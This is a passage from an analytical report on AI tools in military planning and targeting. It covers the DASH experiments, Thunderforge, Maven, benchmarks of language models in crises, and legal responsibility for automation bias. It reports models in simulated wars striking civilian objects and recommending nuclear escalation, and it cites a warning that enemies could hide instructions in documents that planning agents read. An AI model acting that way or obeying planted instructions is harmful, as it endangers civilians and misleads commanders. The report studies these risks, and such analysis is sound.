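According to the official account, a single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. One fault therefore caused at least two thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations. Staff who discover such a fault can reject every option that has it. Unless they discover it, the same mistake may appear in option after option, and comparing the options won't reveal it.

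### DASH-3

In the third experiment, in September 2025, the task changed from choosing weapons to writing courses of action. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, again with seven teams of developers. The problems ranged from standard air force tasks, such as planning an airstrike or redirecting aircraft after damage to their home base, to unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel drifting at sea. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The AI tools took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were valid.

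Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, whose contents people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the best tool had already prepared the same material for its software by reformatting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing COAs is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

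The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do their usual work. But in a real war, tired and fairly junior staff would also face problems they had never practised, so software that copes with those conditions would be useful.

The meaning of "valid" is less clear. The Air Force evaluated the plans, but neither Henley nor Breaking Defense explains who the judges were, what they checked, how many plans they saw or whether they knew which ones came from software. A judge who mainly checks fuel, range and timing will favour a program that never omits a figure, but might rank the same plans differently when looking for one the enemy won't expect.

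The general's example of a subtle error in DASH-2 involved weather, which the simulation in DASH-3 could not fully include. The organisers instead added weather effects by hand, such as closing an airfield. The 97% result therefore cannot show that the companies had fixed that sort of error.

### The other tools and the enemy

The Air Force gave a validity figure only for the best tool in DASH-3. The best of several results tends to overstate how good the tool is. If each of the seven teams' tools produced valid plans 90% of the time, and judges looked at 30 plans from each, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one tool scored 29 out of 30 (97%) or better. With hundreds of plans per tool, luck would matter much less. A headquarters also needs to know how its own tool performed, and the 70% in DASH-2 suggests that this could be considerably worse than the best.

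A valid plan can also fail against an enemy who reacts. It can have enough fuel, the right weapons and a workable timetable and still lead aircraft into an ambush. The DASH accounts give no results for plans against a thinking opponent, and COA-GPT faced a scripted opponent. *IFPV* (2026), a research system in which AI agents play the enemy, reports a suppression rate 31.8% higher than with traditional rule-based testing, so a plan that passes against a scripted enemy may do worse against one that adapts. Its opponents were still simulated, and real commanders may act in ways that neither kind of software simulates.

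### Whether staff would catch the bad plans

The general's answer to flawed plans was to keep a human in the loop, but DASH-3 gives some reason to doubt how well that would work. In that experiment, 52% of the operators' own options were invalid, and the operators presumably did not notice what was wrong with most of those. They would have the same gaps in knowledge when checking a machine's plan. For example, an airman who has never worked with electronic warfare would struggle to tell that the software had picked the wrong jammer. However, spotting an error can be easier than avoiding one, and an officer with a finished plan has more time to look for errors.

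People can also make a good plan worse. Suppose staff repair half of a tool's invalid plans but spoil some of its valid ones by changing them. If 97% of the tool's plans are valid, the staff do more harm than good once they spoil more than about 1.5% of the valid plans. If 70% are valid, that threshold rises to about 21%. On problems like those in the test, an officer who nearly always deferred to the best DASH-3 tool would be showing calibrated trust, not automation bias, but it is hard to know whether the next problem is like those in the test.

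Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, said in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools* that teams of people and machines will outperform either working alone. She may be right, but the published DASH-3 percentages compare people with software and don't include a separate result for the two working together. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that she started out sceptical and came to trust the tools because some of their outputs were "about 80% solutions". Treating the output as a draft, as she did, is a good habit, but people tend to lose it when the drafts are nearly always fine.

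The hardest errors to catch may be omissions. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested twenty recent language models on mission analysis, the step before writing courses of action, in which a staff works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks. The models read documents about ten invented crises and wrote briefs, which another AI model graded against 1,257 requirements written by experts. On a sample of the grades, the grading model agreed with four trained planners about as well as the planners agreed with each other.

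The best model got 62% of the requirements right. Overall, the models met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated, but only 33% of those they had to infer. Six in ten failures were omissions. In one case the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". The sentence is fluent and accurate, but a planner could not tell from it which governments to call. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong numbers, which a reader can check against the source. To notice a missing requirement, she has to know that it belongs there, which means doing much of the analysis herself.

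The researchers had no briefs written by people for comparison, so the 62% does not show that models are worse than a human staff. It also does not contradict the 97% in DASH-3, where the problems were narrower and the winning company had prepared the data. But mission analysis is done before the plans are written, so if it misses a restriction on where aircraft may fly, the software could write thirty plans that are unusable even though they are valid in every other respect.

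Later experiments have not yet established how well staff check AI-written plans. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that a follow-up in May 2026 again showed faster decisions, although analysis was still under way in July. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes another experiment, with a joint Air Force and Space Force crew, that collected data on operators' workload. Such data could help explain why people miss errors, but it does not measure how many they miss.

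### The time it takes to check

The speed figures do not include the time needed to check the plans. For example, if software writes thirty options in one minute and an officer needs five minutes to check each, checking them all takes 150 minutes. The table compares different amounts of checking with the 19 minutes people typically took in DASH-3.

| Options checked, out of 30 | Total time | Compared with 19 minutes by hand |
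|---|---|---|
| None | 1 minute | 18 minutes saved |
| 1 | 6 minutes | 13 minutes saved |
| 3 | 16 minutes | 3 minutes saved |
| 10 | 51 minutes | 32 minutes lost |
| 30 | 151 minutes | 132 minutes lost |

On these assumptions, the software saves time only if the officer checks no more than three options, and it saves the full amount only if the officer checks none. This comparison slightly favors the handmade plan, because it leaves out the time someone should spend checking that plan too. Adding five minutes for that check raises the limit to four options. At the rate of the two busiest tools in DASH-2, an hour's output would be 6,000 solutions, which would take 500 hours to check at five minutes each.

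An officer who needs only one workable plan can stop checking at the first that passes. If 97% of the options are valid, this takes a little over five minutes on average, and at 70% it takes about seven. This is probably the best argument that the time savings are real, but it assumes that the officer can recognise a valid plan. He also gives up the chance to compare many options, which is one of the main benefits Ohlund claims for the tools.

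A headquarters could also divide the work among ten officers, who could check thirty options in 15 minutes, though this would still take 150 minutes of their combined time. Software could do some of the checking, for instance by rejecting any plan in which an aircraft runs out of fuel. That would work well for rules that somebody has thought to write down, but less well for problems that neither the planning tool nor the checking tool takes into account, such as a sensor that fails in fog.

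The remaining way to save time is to let the software choose which plans people see. Collins reports that the two busiest tools in DASH-2 ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. An officer who reads only the top three of 300 options can check them thoroughly in 15 minutes and still finish sooner than he would by hand. But he has let the software reject the other 297, and if it ranked the best plan 200th, he will probably never find out.

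## Thunderforge, Maven and the automatic design of whole operations

The Army and Air Force experiments tested tools that wrote plans for single, limited problems. The Pentagon is now buying software to support whole campaigns, which can involve thousands of targets, flights and deliveries. Two regional commands are trying out the Thunderforge planning system, and staff across the military use Maven for transport, supplies and budgets as well as targeting. There is no public evidence that software has designed a whole operation by itself, but the Pentagon is working on most of the parts this would require.

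### Thunderforge

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded the prototype contract in March 2025. Scale AI leads the work, Microsoft supplies a language model and the defence company Anduril contributes its Lattice software. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the office wanted software that could summarise large amounts of information, draft plans and orders, and compare courses of action in automated wargames. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to receive it first.

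A plan for a whole theatre of war can take two years to write and then sit in a binder, according to *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), in which the contractor Scale AI promotes its own product. Staffs can test such plans in detailed simulations, but these need specialists to run them and can take days, so staffs often skip them in a crisis. With Thunderforge, a planner types a question in ordinary language. An AI agent, a program that works towards a goal in several steps and can use other software, sends the question to a simulator and reports the results. Other agents can then change the assumptions and run the simulation again.

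Thunderforge also has agents that examine a plan from the viewpoint of different military domains and identify weaknesses the planners overlooked, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an excerpt from the magazine IEEE Spectrum. An agent might flag, for example, that the air and naval plans both rely on the same fuel. Bryce Goodman, who leads the project, acknowledged that a language model might present a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia.

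Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) had reported in May that the command would use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. By January 2026 both commands were testing the system.

The only performance figure comes from promotional material. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, reports that an unnamed research organisation found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with results at least as good as those of control groups. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book, applies the same 36% to strategic and operational planning in general, which is a much broader claim. If mission analysis takes a fifth of planning time, doing it in 36% less time shortens the whole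 process by only about 7%. Without knowing how many teams took part or who judged their work, it is hard to put much weight on either claim.

### Maven beyond targeting

In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record". *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) says this formal status should secure Maven's funding and spread its use. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven had more than 50,000 users. By September every combatant command used it, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reported that it also handled data on logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgets.

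The best-documented example comes from Transportation Command, which moves troops, cargo and the wounded. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the command moved data scientists into its operations centre when the Iran war began and asked them to deliver a first version of each tool within 24 hours. They built about 33 apps in two weeks. One summarised the State Department cables most likely to affect the command's work, such as those about overflight permission. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise the previous day's movements for the commander, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours.

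These tools save a lot of work, but they can cause omission errors. Suppose 400 cables arrive, and the cable tool forwards ten but misses one that withdraws overflight permission. An officer who read a random 39 of the other 390 would have only a 10% chance of finding it.

Supplies and transport also determine which operations are possible, so software can influence a campaign without proposing a target. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown's CSET, examines proposals for using software to help resupply artillery units with ammunition and shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions. Navigator, a logistics planning program, is closer to use because it already runs inside Maven, according to Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software*.

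### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued a strategy memo that set up seven "pace-setting projects". The most relevant here is Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up simulations, and Swarm Forge to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. The remaining four cover weapons development, deterrence, access to AI models, and agents for office work.

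The Department of War launched Agent Network in June with three regional commands. Its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. It says the system does not select or strike targets by itself. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses will be in decision-making and "predictive targeting".

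| Project | Contract or stated aim | Use described in public |
|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge | Draft, simulate and criticise plans for whole theatres | A tabletop exercise in 2025, then testing at two commands |
| Maven beyond targeting | Put operations, logistics and budget data on one platform | Dozens of transport apps during the Iran war |
| Agent Network | Supply agents from campaign planning to strikes | Launched in June 2026, with no known results |
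| GenAI.mil | Give three million personnel access to AI models | Over 60,000 agents by May 2026, for tasks such as searching US law |

The memo also gives officials reasons to use AI more. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", and ordered that future funding depend mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. A team is therefore more likely to keep its budget if staff use its software often, whether or not they rely on it wisely.

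Hegseth also wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. This would give staff the most capable models available, but make it harder for them to judge how much to trust each one. A planner who has spent months learning that a model underestimates fuel needs may find that its replacement gets fuel right and makes a different mistake.

### Five steps of delegation

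A commander could hand over an operation one kind of task at a time, in an order like the plausible one in the table. The last two rows are a forecast, at least for whole operations.

| What the software does | What a commander can still check | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts data | Anything it shows, but hardly what it leaves out | Yes, in routine use |
| Nominates targets | The evidence for each target, if there is time | Yes, in war |
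| Drafts options | Whether each option is workable, but rarely the ones it discarded | Yes, in experiments and tests |
| Sets the forces, timing, priorities and thresholds | Individual settings, but rarely how they interact | Forecast, though tools exist for some settings |
| Replans during the operation, while people intervene by exception | Mainly the changes it reports | Forecast |

Software already makes some of the choices in the fourth row. Maven recommends weapons, for instance, and Lavender's users set a threshold that determined how many people it listed. Software has not yet chosen all the main settings of an operation together.

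Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy's coastal missiles within three days while harming as few civilians as possible. The software proposes using 40 aircraft, striking launchers before radars, accepting any target with a confidence score of at least 85%, and using satellite images up to 30 days old. The commander will probably discuss the number of aircraft. The age limit for images determines which sites need new images before a strike, though it looks like a technical detail. If he cuts the limit to seven days, analysts may need new images of 200 sites, and the operation may take longer than three days. By proposing 30 days, the software has in effect set how much risk to civilians is acceptable to meet the deadline, and the commander might approve that choice without noticing it.

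In a traditional headquarters, the intelligence section might object to using old images while the operations section objected to a delay, and the commander would hear the argument. Scale AI expects agents to take over many of these sections' functions, including weighing trade-offs. That would save time, but the commander would no longer hear the disagreement from which he now learns that there is a choice to make.

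The last step would be to let the system change the plan after the operation has begun. Scale AI describes "living plans" that would update themselves from sensor data, but says they are not yet a capability. A system that revised its plan every ten minutes would produce 288 versions in two days. If it asked for approval only for the most important 5% of changes, the commander would see about 14 of them. The others might each be harmless, but twenty that each moved a unit slightly closer to a town could add up to a move the commander would have refused.

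In Patriot's automatic mode, operators could only veto what the system was about to do. It is a narrow precedent, because Patriot dealt with one kind of decision at a time, whereas a system that replans a campaign would also change the conditions for later decisions. Such a system would be more exposed to deception as well. Scale AI warns that an enemy could hide instructions in documents that agents read, and that people in a hurry might then approve plausible but wrong plans. If the software carried out minor changes without asking, wrong ones could take effect without anyone approving them.

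### Fewer errors and larger failures

In *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together*, Bellotti (2021) compares military AI to the automation of computer servers. Administrators used to configure servers by hand, and sometimes mistyped a command or forgot a machine. Engineers then wrote software that configures servers automatically from instructions in a text file. Routine mistakes became rarer, and companies could build larger and faster systems. But the remaining mistakes could spread through many systems almost at once, and in November 2020 one such bug disabled a large part of the internet for several hours.

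Software that sets the parameters of a whole operation could fail in the same way. Suppose planners working by hand get about 10 of the 1,000 targets in an operation wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. Software normally gets only one wrong, but in one operation out of 200 a bad setting makes 400 targets wrong. The average falls from 10 wrong targets per operation to about 3, so the software looks like a clear improvement. It would also have a 61% chance of getting through 100 operations without a large failure, and staff would have good reason to trust it more after each success.

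However, an error shared by many targets can be easier to find than a few scattered errors. If 400 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, an officer who carefully checks ten at random has a 99% chance of picking at least one wrong target. If only ten are wrong, the chance is about 10%. A brief check before the operation could therefore be very valuable, provided the officer does not rely on the same faulty record, as reviewers apparently did before the Minab strike.

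The comparison with servers is imperfect. A pilot may notice that the target looks like a school, whereas a server carries out a bad instruction automatically. Engineers can also usually restore a server's old settings, but nobody can undo a strike. Bellotti, who worked for a company that sells AI to defence agencies, also describes how Google deliberately caused failures in its most reliable internal services, because other teams had begun to design their systems as if those services could never fail.

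### Language models in simulated crises

If software sets priorities and thresholds, the choice of language model matters, because models make different choices in the same situation. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 act as agents in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war prohibit, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the simulations went on, with a score for accepted harm rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

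These were ordinary commercial models, older than the ones now in service, and they made decisions themselves instead of advising an officer who could refuse. The rise in accepted harm may reflect a tendency of the models or the worsening of the simulated wars over time. Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The difference between models is the more useful result, because a command that replaces one model with another may also change how its plans treat civilians.

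Newer models differ too. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (3 December 2026) reports a test of eight leading models, which the company did not name, on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. Scale AI developed the test with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the scenarios about escalation, where the options ranged from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons, some models recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 23% of the time and others 8%. There is no correct rate to compare these with, so the test does not show which models gave better advice.

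It does show that a single answer can mislead. When asked each escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions on average. If every question were equally unstable, a model would give its usual answer about 84% of the time, since 0.84 to the fifth power is roughly 0.43. A commander who asked once would then have about a one-in-six chance of getting an unusual answer, with nothing to mark it as unusual.

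The country a model advised affected its choices more than pressure in the wording did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States, while sentences that pushed towards a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. This could matter for automated wargames. Some American plans will look reckless if a model plays a North Korean commander as very ready to use nuclear weapons and safe if it plays him as cautious, but neither result would show what the real commander would do.

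Both studies measured what models recommend, not what officers do with the recommendations. An experienced officer might immediately reject a nuclear option but still accept the same model's less dramatic predictions of enemy behavior.

### Why delegation may spread

Supporters of these systems argue that the faster side will win. Tadross and Jonker (2026), who work for Scale AI, make this case in the company's paper, *Securing America's Decision Advantage*. They compare the advantage of speed to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for each of the opponent's, and argue that keeping a human in the loop delays action. They also describe Chinese plans for an AI "command brain", but concede that many Chinese systems are immature. If each side believes that the other is about to stop requiring human approval, both have a reason to do so first.

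The argument from speed is much stronger for some decisions than for others. A crew facing a missile may have seconds. But suppose a brigade needs ten hours to plan an attack and 24 hours to get into position. Software that plans in a minute, followed by a 30-minute human review, cuts the total from 34 hours to about 24.5. Removing the review as well would save only another half hour, or 2%. In operations like this, most of the time saved comes from faster planning, so a commander can keep the review and lose little time.

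High scores for machine-made plans also put pressure on officers to accept them. The best tool in the Air Force's 2025 experiments produced valid plans twice as often as people did, and an officer who rejected such a plan and then failed would have to explain why. But when software tests many plans in a simulator and recommends the one with the highest score, that score is probably too high, and the best tool's own result may be too high for the same reason. Suppose that 1,000 plans all have a real 60% chance of success, and that the simulator's estimates are typically off by five percentage points in either direction. The highest-scoring plan will then score about 76%. With only ten plans, the highest score would be about 68%. A commander should therefore want the chosen plan tested again, preferably in a different simulator.

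Delegation could also become hard to reverse because people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. According to CSET, an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Many of the posts removed by such staff cuts are ones where junior staff learn the work. Intelligence personnel told Bellotti's company that senior analysts had developed their judgment through years of dull work at lower levels. The same may be true of planners, though interviews like these do not show how fast people lose the skill.

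Official policy may speed up the loss of the old skills. Under the January strategy, exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI" face a funding review, which could discourage staffs from practising without software. An exercise in which the software fails halfway through would presumably still count while keeping those skills in use. Training is also struggling to keep up with the new tools. An official in charge of Maven training told the U.S. Army in early 2026 that the system was spreading so fast that instruction had to come as quickly as possible.

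The options that software offers may also shift authority away from a commander, though less obviously. For example, software might offer him three plans that all begin with strikes on air defences but differ in which aircraft to use. He could deliberate for a long time and reject two of them without ever considering whether to wait a week for negotiations. He would formally have made the decision, but the software would have settled the most important part, whether to strike or wait. Human staffs also narrow commanders' options in this way, but a commander can ask his staff what they left out and why, whereas a model's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. Scale AI itself warns that a convincing rationale can hide an error.

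### What may hold it back

Military leaders reply that people will continue to set the goals. Retired Lieutenant General Neil Thurgood, quoted in EIN Presswire's *LANPAC 2026* (2026), said that AI "is not designed to replace the commander" but to help him make better and faster decisions. That may remain formally true through all five steps. But if the goal is to destroy the missiles quickly with little harm to civilians, whoever or whatever chooses the thresholds decides how to balance speed against harm. The commander limits delegation much more if he also sets a few of those thresholds, such as the age of the oldest image he will accept.

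Officers may also reject the software's plan and write their own. By a rough estimate, the West Point cadets rejected half of the AI's valid corrections in the aircraft test, and Israeli personnel were more willing to approve strikes based on human intelligence than strikes based on software. But the cadets had already chosen an answer when they received the advice. A planner who receives a finished draft before thinking about the problem has no plan of his own to defend, so he may be easier to persuade. Staffs could reproduce the cadets' situation by sketching their own plan before they open the software's.

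Critic agents are probably the most promising technical answer. An agent that looks for flaws in a plan written by people leaves them in charge of the design and keeps them in practice, and a false criticism takes time to check but need not change the plan. Critic agents are less reassuring when the same language model writes and criticises the plan, because it may repeat its own mistakes, as a model that plays both sides of a wargame can. Staff will also stop reading the criticism if most of it is wrong. If an agent raises 20 objections to a plan and two are valid, a tired officer who reads only the first five has about a 45% chance of seeing at least one valid objection. No published results show how many real flaws Thunderforge's critics find or how many false alarms they raise.

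For now, missing data may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. CSET found that access to data, not the difficulty of writing software, was the main barrier in both of its case studies. Much of the data a planning tool would need exists only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. If the number of remaining shells is in a file on one officer's laptop, for example, the tool cannot use it to schedule an ammunition delivery.

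This barrier may not last. Hegseth's memo requires officials who refuse a data request from the Pentagon's AI office to justify the refusal within seven days, and Transportation Command's 33 apps show how quickly engineers can build tools when the data is available. But available data can still be wrong. If a unit last updated its spreadsheet a week ago, a supply officer who knows the unit might phone to ask how many shells are left. Software that reads the spreadsheet will plan with the old number unless someone has programmed it to check the date.

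## Who is responsible when the operator trusted the machine

As software takes over more of an operation, it becomes harder to decide who should answer for its mistakes. Under the rules of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes, an operator who honestly believed a machine's wrong advice when he approved an attack would probably escape conviction, however careless he had been. His commander and the software's developer usually would too. The state could still owe compensation.

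### Prosecuting the operator

*Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) describes an armed drone patrolling a war zone for targets. The drone identifies a vehicle as an enemy military one and prompts its operator to authorize a strike. He does, and the vehicle turns out to be a civilian car. Suppose also that the live video showed a family tying suitcases to the roof, but the operator looked only at the software's label. A prosecutor charges him with intentionally directing an attack against civilians.

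The ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, normally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. He knows of a circumstance if he is aware that it exists. For this crime, the prosecutor must also prove that the operator meant civilians to be the object of the attack. The operator thought the people in the car were soldiers, so he did not know they were civilians and could not have meant to attack civilians.

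The prosecutor has a few ways around this, but none is promising. ICC judges have accepted that an attack was indiscriminate as evidence of intent, but the defendant must at least have known that civilians were in the area. The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed that knowledge include wilful blindness, in which someone realises that a fact is probably true and avoids confirming it so that he can deny knowing it. By 2023 no ICC ruling had adopted the idea. It also fits automation bias poorly, because a biased operator usually skips the check in the belief that there is nothing to find.

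If the vehicle had been military but the blast had killed twenty civilians whom the software had missed, the operator might instead be charged with causing excessive harm to bystanders. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the operator himself judged the harm excessive, which he would not have done if his screen showed no bystanders.

Other courts require less. For the crime of attacking civilians, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only recklessness, meaning that the person accepted that a result was possible without being certain of it. A country could go further and punish negligence, which covers people who were unaware of a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The table applies these standards to different versions of the operator.

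| What the operator thought | Intent and knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| He knew the car was civilian | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| He saw the suitcases, had doubts and approved anyway | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
| He never considered an error, though a careful operator would have | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
| He had no fair chance to notice the error | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

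An operator with strong automation bias was therefore probably reckless if the suitcases made him doubt the label. If he had weak automation bias and never looked at the video, he could probably be held responsible only under a law against negligence.

### Whether the bias excuses him

The operator's lawyer would argue that the operator made a mistake of fact. Under the Rome Statute, this leads to an acquittal if the mistake meant that he lacked the required intent or knowledge. An honest mistake is enough, even an unreasonable one, although a court may suspect that a very unreasonable mistake was invented. Automation bias can therefore help explain how a competent person came to believe something obviously wrong, though it is not an excuse in itself. The lawyer could cite the experiments in which pathologists gave up correct estimates for a machine's wrong ones.

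The more completely an operator trusts the machine, the better his defence, even against a charge of recklessness, because someone who never considers that the machine might be wrong cannot knowingly accept that risk. Teaching operators about a system's faults makes them easier to convict, so an army that wanted to protect its operators from prosecution would have a reason to teach them less.

The defence is weaker for someone who knows the error rate. One of the Israeli officers who approved names from Lavender believed about one in ten was wrong. He could honestly think that any one person was probably a militant. But if he approved 100 names and the errors were unrelated, the chance that all 100 were right would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. A prosecutor could argue that he knew wrongful deaths would occur in the ordinary course of events. His lawyers would answer that each attack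 requires its own intent, and that he was aiming at a militant every time. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger against whoever approved the procedure, since that person decided in advance to accept the errors.

Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a crime of negligence, or even one that requires no proof of the operator's state of mind, with lighter sentences than for intentional crimes. He hopes this would make operators more careful. An experiment that Cummings describes gives this some support, since people who had to justify their performance in simulated flights made fewer omission and commission errors. Coco notes that other researchers dispute the effect. An operator who feared prison for approving a wrong target might also start rejecting correct ones, which in air defence could also kill people.

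### The commander, the developer and the state

A military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under his control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to act. Coco identifies two obstacles to applying this rule to automation bias, even though the "should have known" standard seems to fit it. First, a drone is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. Second, an operator who lacked the required mental element has not committed one either, so there is no crime for which the commander could be responsible. The lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that a "crime" here could mean a prohibited act, whether or not anyone is guilty of it. Coco finds no support for this in the case law.

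A commander can also commit a crime himself. If he orders a strike knowing that the building is a school, a prosecutor can charge him without relying on command responsibility. The case is harder if he sets aside a warning that a record is old, as CNN's sources said happened before the Minab strike, because the old record may well be correct.

A developer who deliberately programmed a drone to attack civilian cars could also face charges. Poor design is different because an engineer who released an unreliable classifier would usually know nothing about the attack in which it failed. Companies may also deny that the relevant check was their job, as Palantir did after Minab. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 brought civil claims against the United States and companies that helped build Aegis, but a US appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat.

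Under international law, a state can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law when its soldiers make an honest and reasonable mistake, but a state can pay without settling that question. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without accepting legal liability.

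Paying compensation does not establish whether the operators had time to look at the video. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) argues that how much blame individuals deserve depends on the conditions in which the military made them decide. It recommends that armed forces measure how working with AI changes people's decisions, which would give investigators evidence beyond the last person's click.

### The responsibility gap

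Long before today's targeting software, philosophers worried about harm for which nobody is responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the traditional rule that a machine's maker or operator is responsible for what it does, which is fair only if they can predict its behaviour. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways neither could have predicted, so blaming them would be unfair. Matthias considers it unrealistic to give up such machines and concludes that society faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

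Robert Sparrow applied the problem of responsibility to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He added the premise that fighting a war justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, and then ruled out each candidate. The programmers cannot foresee what an autonomous weapon will do, and the commander does not control which target it picks. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

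Neither argument quite fits the drone operator, who approved the target himself and could have looked at the video. He would go free because the law requires a guilty mind, and he would also go free if the wrong label had come from an old paper file. When software only advises, the responsibility gap comes less from unpredictable machines than from how an organisation divides the work. The engineer may know the error rate and the operator may see the car, but neither knows enough to recognise the mistake. Santoni de Sio (2021), who traces the debate back to Matthias, distinguishes gaps in blame from gaps in accountability. For example, an officer who does not deserve punishment may still owe the victims' families an explanation.

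One reply to the responsibility gap is that people can accept responsibility in advance. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) gives the example of a guided torpedo, which makes no moral decision when it hits a ship because people made that decision when they launched it. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", in which commanders accept responsibility beforehand for what an autonomous system does. For example, a commander might sign a directive that lets a drone attack armoured vehicles in a certain valley for six hours. If the drone hit a tractor there, he would be responsible for having accepted that risk. The approach works well for risks he understood. If he had never learned how often the drone confuses tractors with tanks, or had no real choice about signing, his signature would do much less to make him responsible.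 *Meaningful human command* itself holds that commanders without autonomy cannot bear responsibility.

Other philosophers reply that many people are responsible. An engineer who hid a fault and a trainer who told crews to trust the system may both deserve blame, and one person's blame need not reduce the other's. This seems right about moral blame, but in criminal court prosecutors must prove a case against each person, and perhaps none of them did enough to be convicted.

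Armed forces tend to prefer a simpler rule, that whoever deploys the system is responsible. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US Defense Department institute DKI APCSS, warns that leaders may use machine outputs as "moral insulation" and insists that they remain answerable for the use of force. The rule gives commanders a reason to ask about error rates before they use a system. But it is fair only if they can get an answer and can refuse to deploy a system that is not good enough.

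### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the opposite outcome, in which the nearest person takes the blame and the technical system is protected. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which protects the people inside. An Army board's recommendation to reprimand the Patriot tactical director may be an example.

A criminal court might acquit the drone operator because he lacked intent, but the army might still end his career over the same accident, because disciplinary action usually requires less proof. The engineers and the officers who set his workload might face neither prosecution nor discipline.

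A law against negligence would narrow the responsibility gap, but it could also turn operators into crumple zones, meaning they take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Suppose an operator had to review 300 targets in an eight-hour shift, or 96 seconds each. A judge who has studied the video for an hour will find the suitcases obvious. The fair test is what a careful operator would have noticed in 96 seconds, and whoever set the quota should have to explain it.

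Medicine has the same problem. *Diffused responsibility* describes a hypothetical case in which a clinician disagrees with an AI's recommendation but follows it because the system has always been right. The patient is harmed, and the article discusses whether it is fair to hold only the clinician accountable. She is certainly more to blame than someone who had no doubts. But the hospital that bought the system and encouraged her to rely on it also contributed to the decision.

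### Distance from the act

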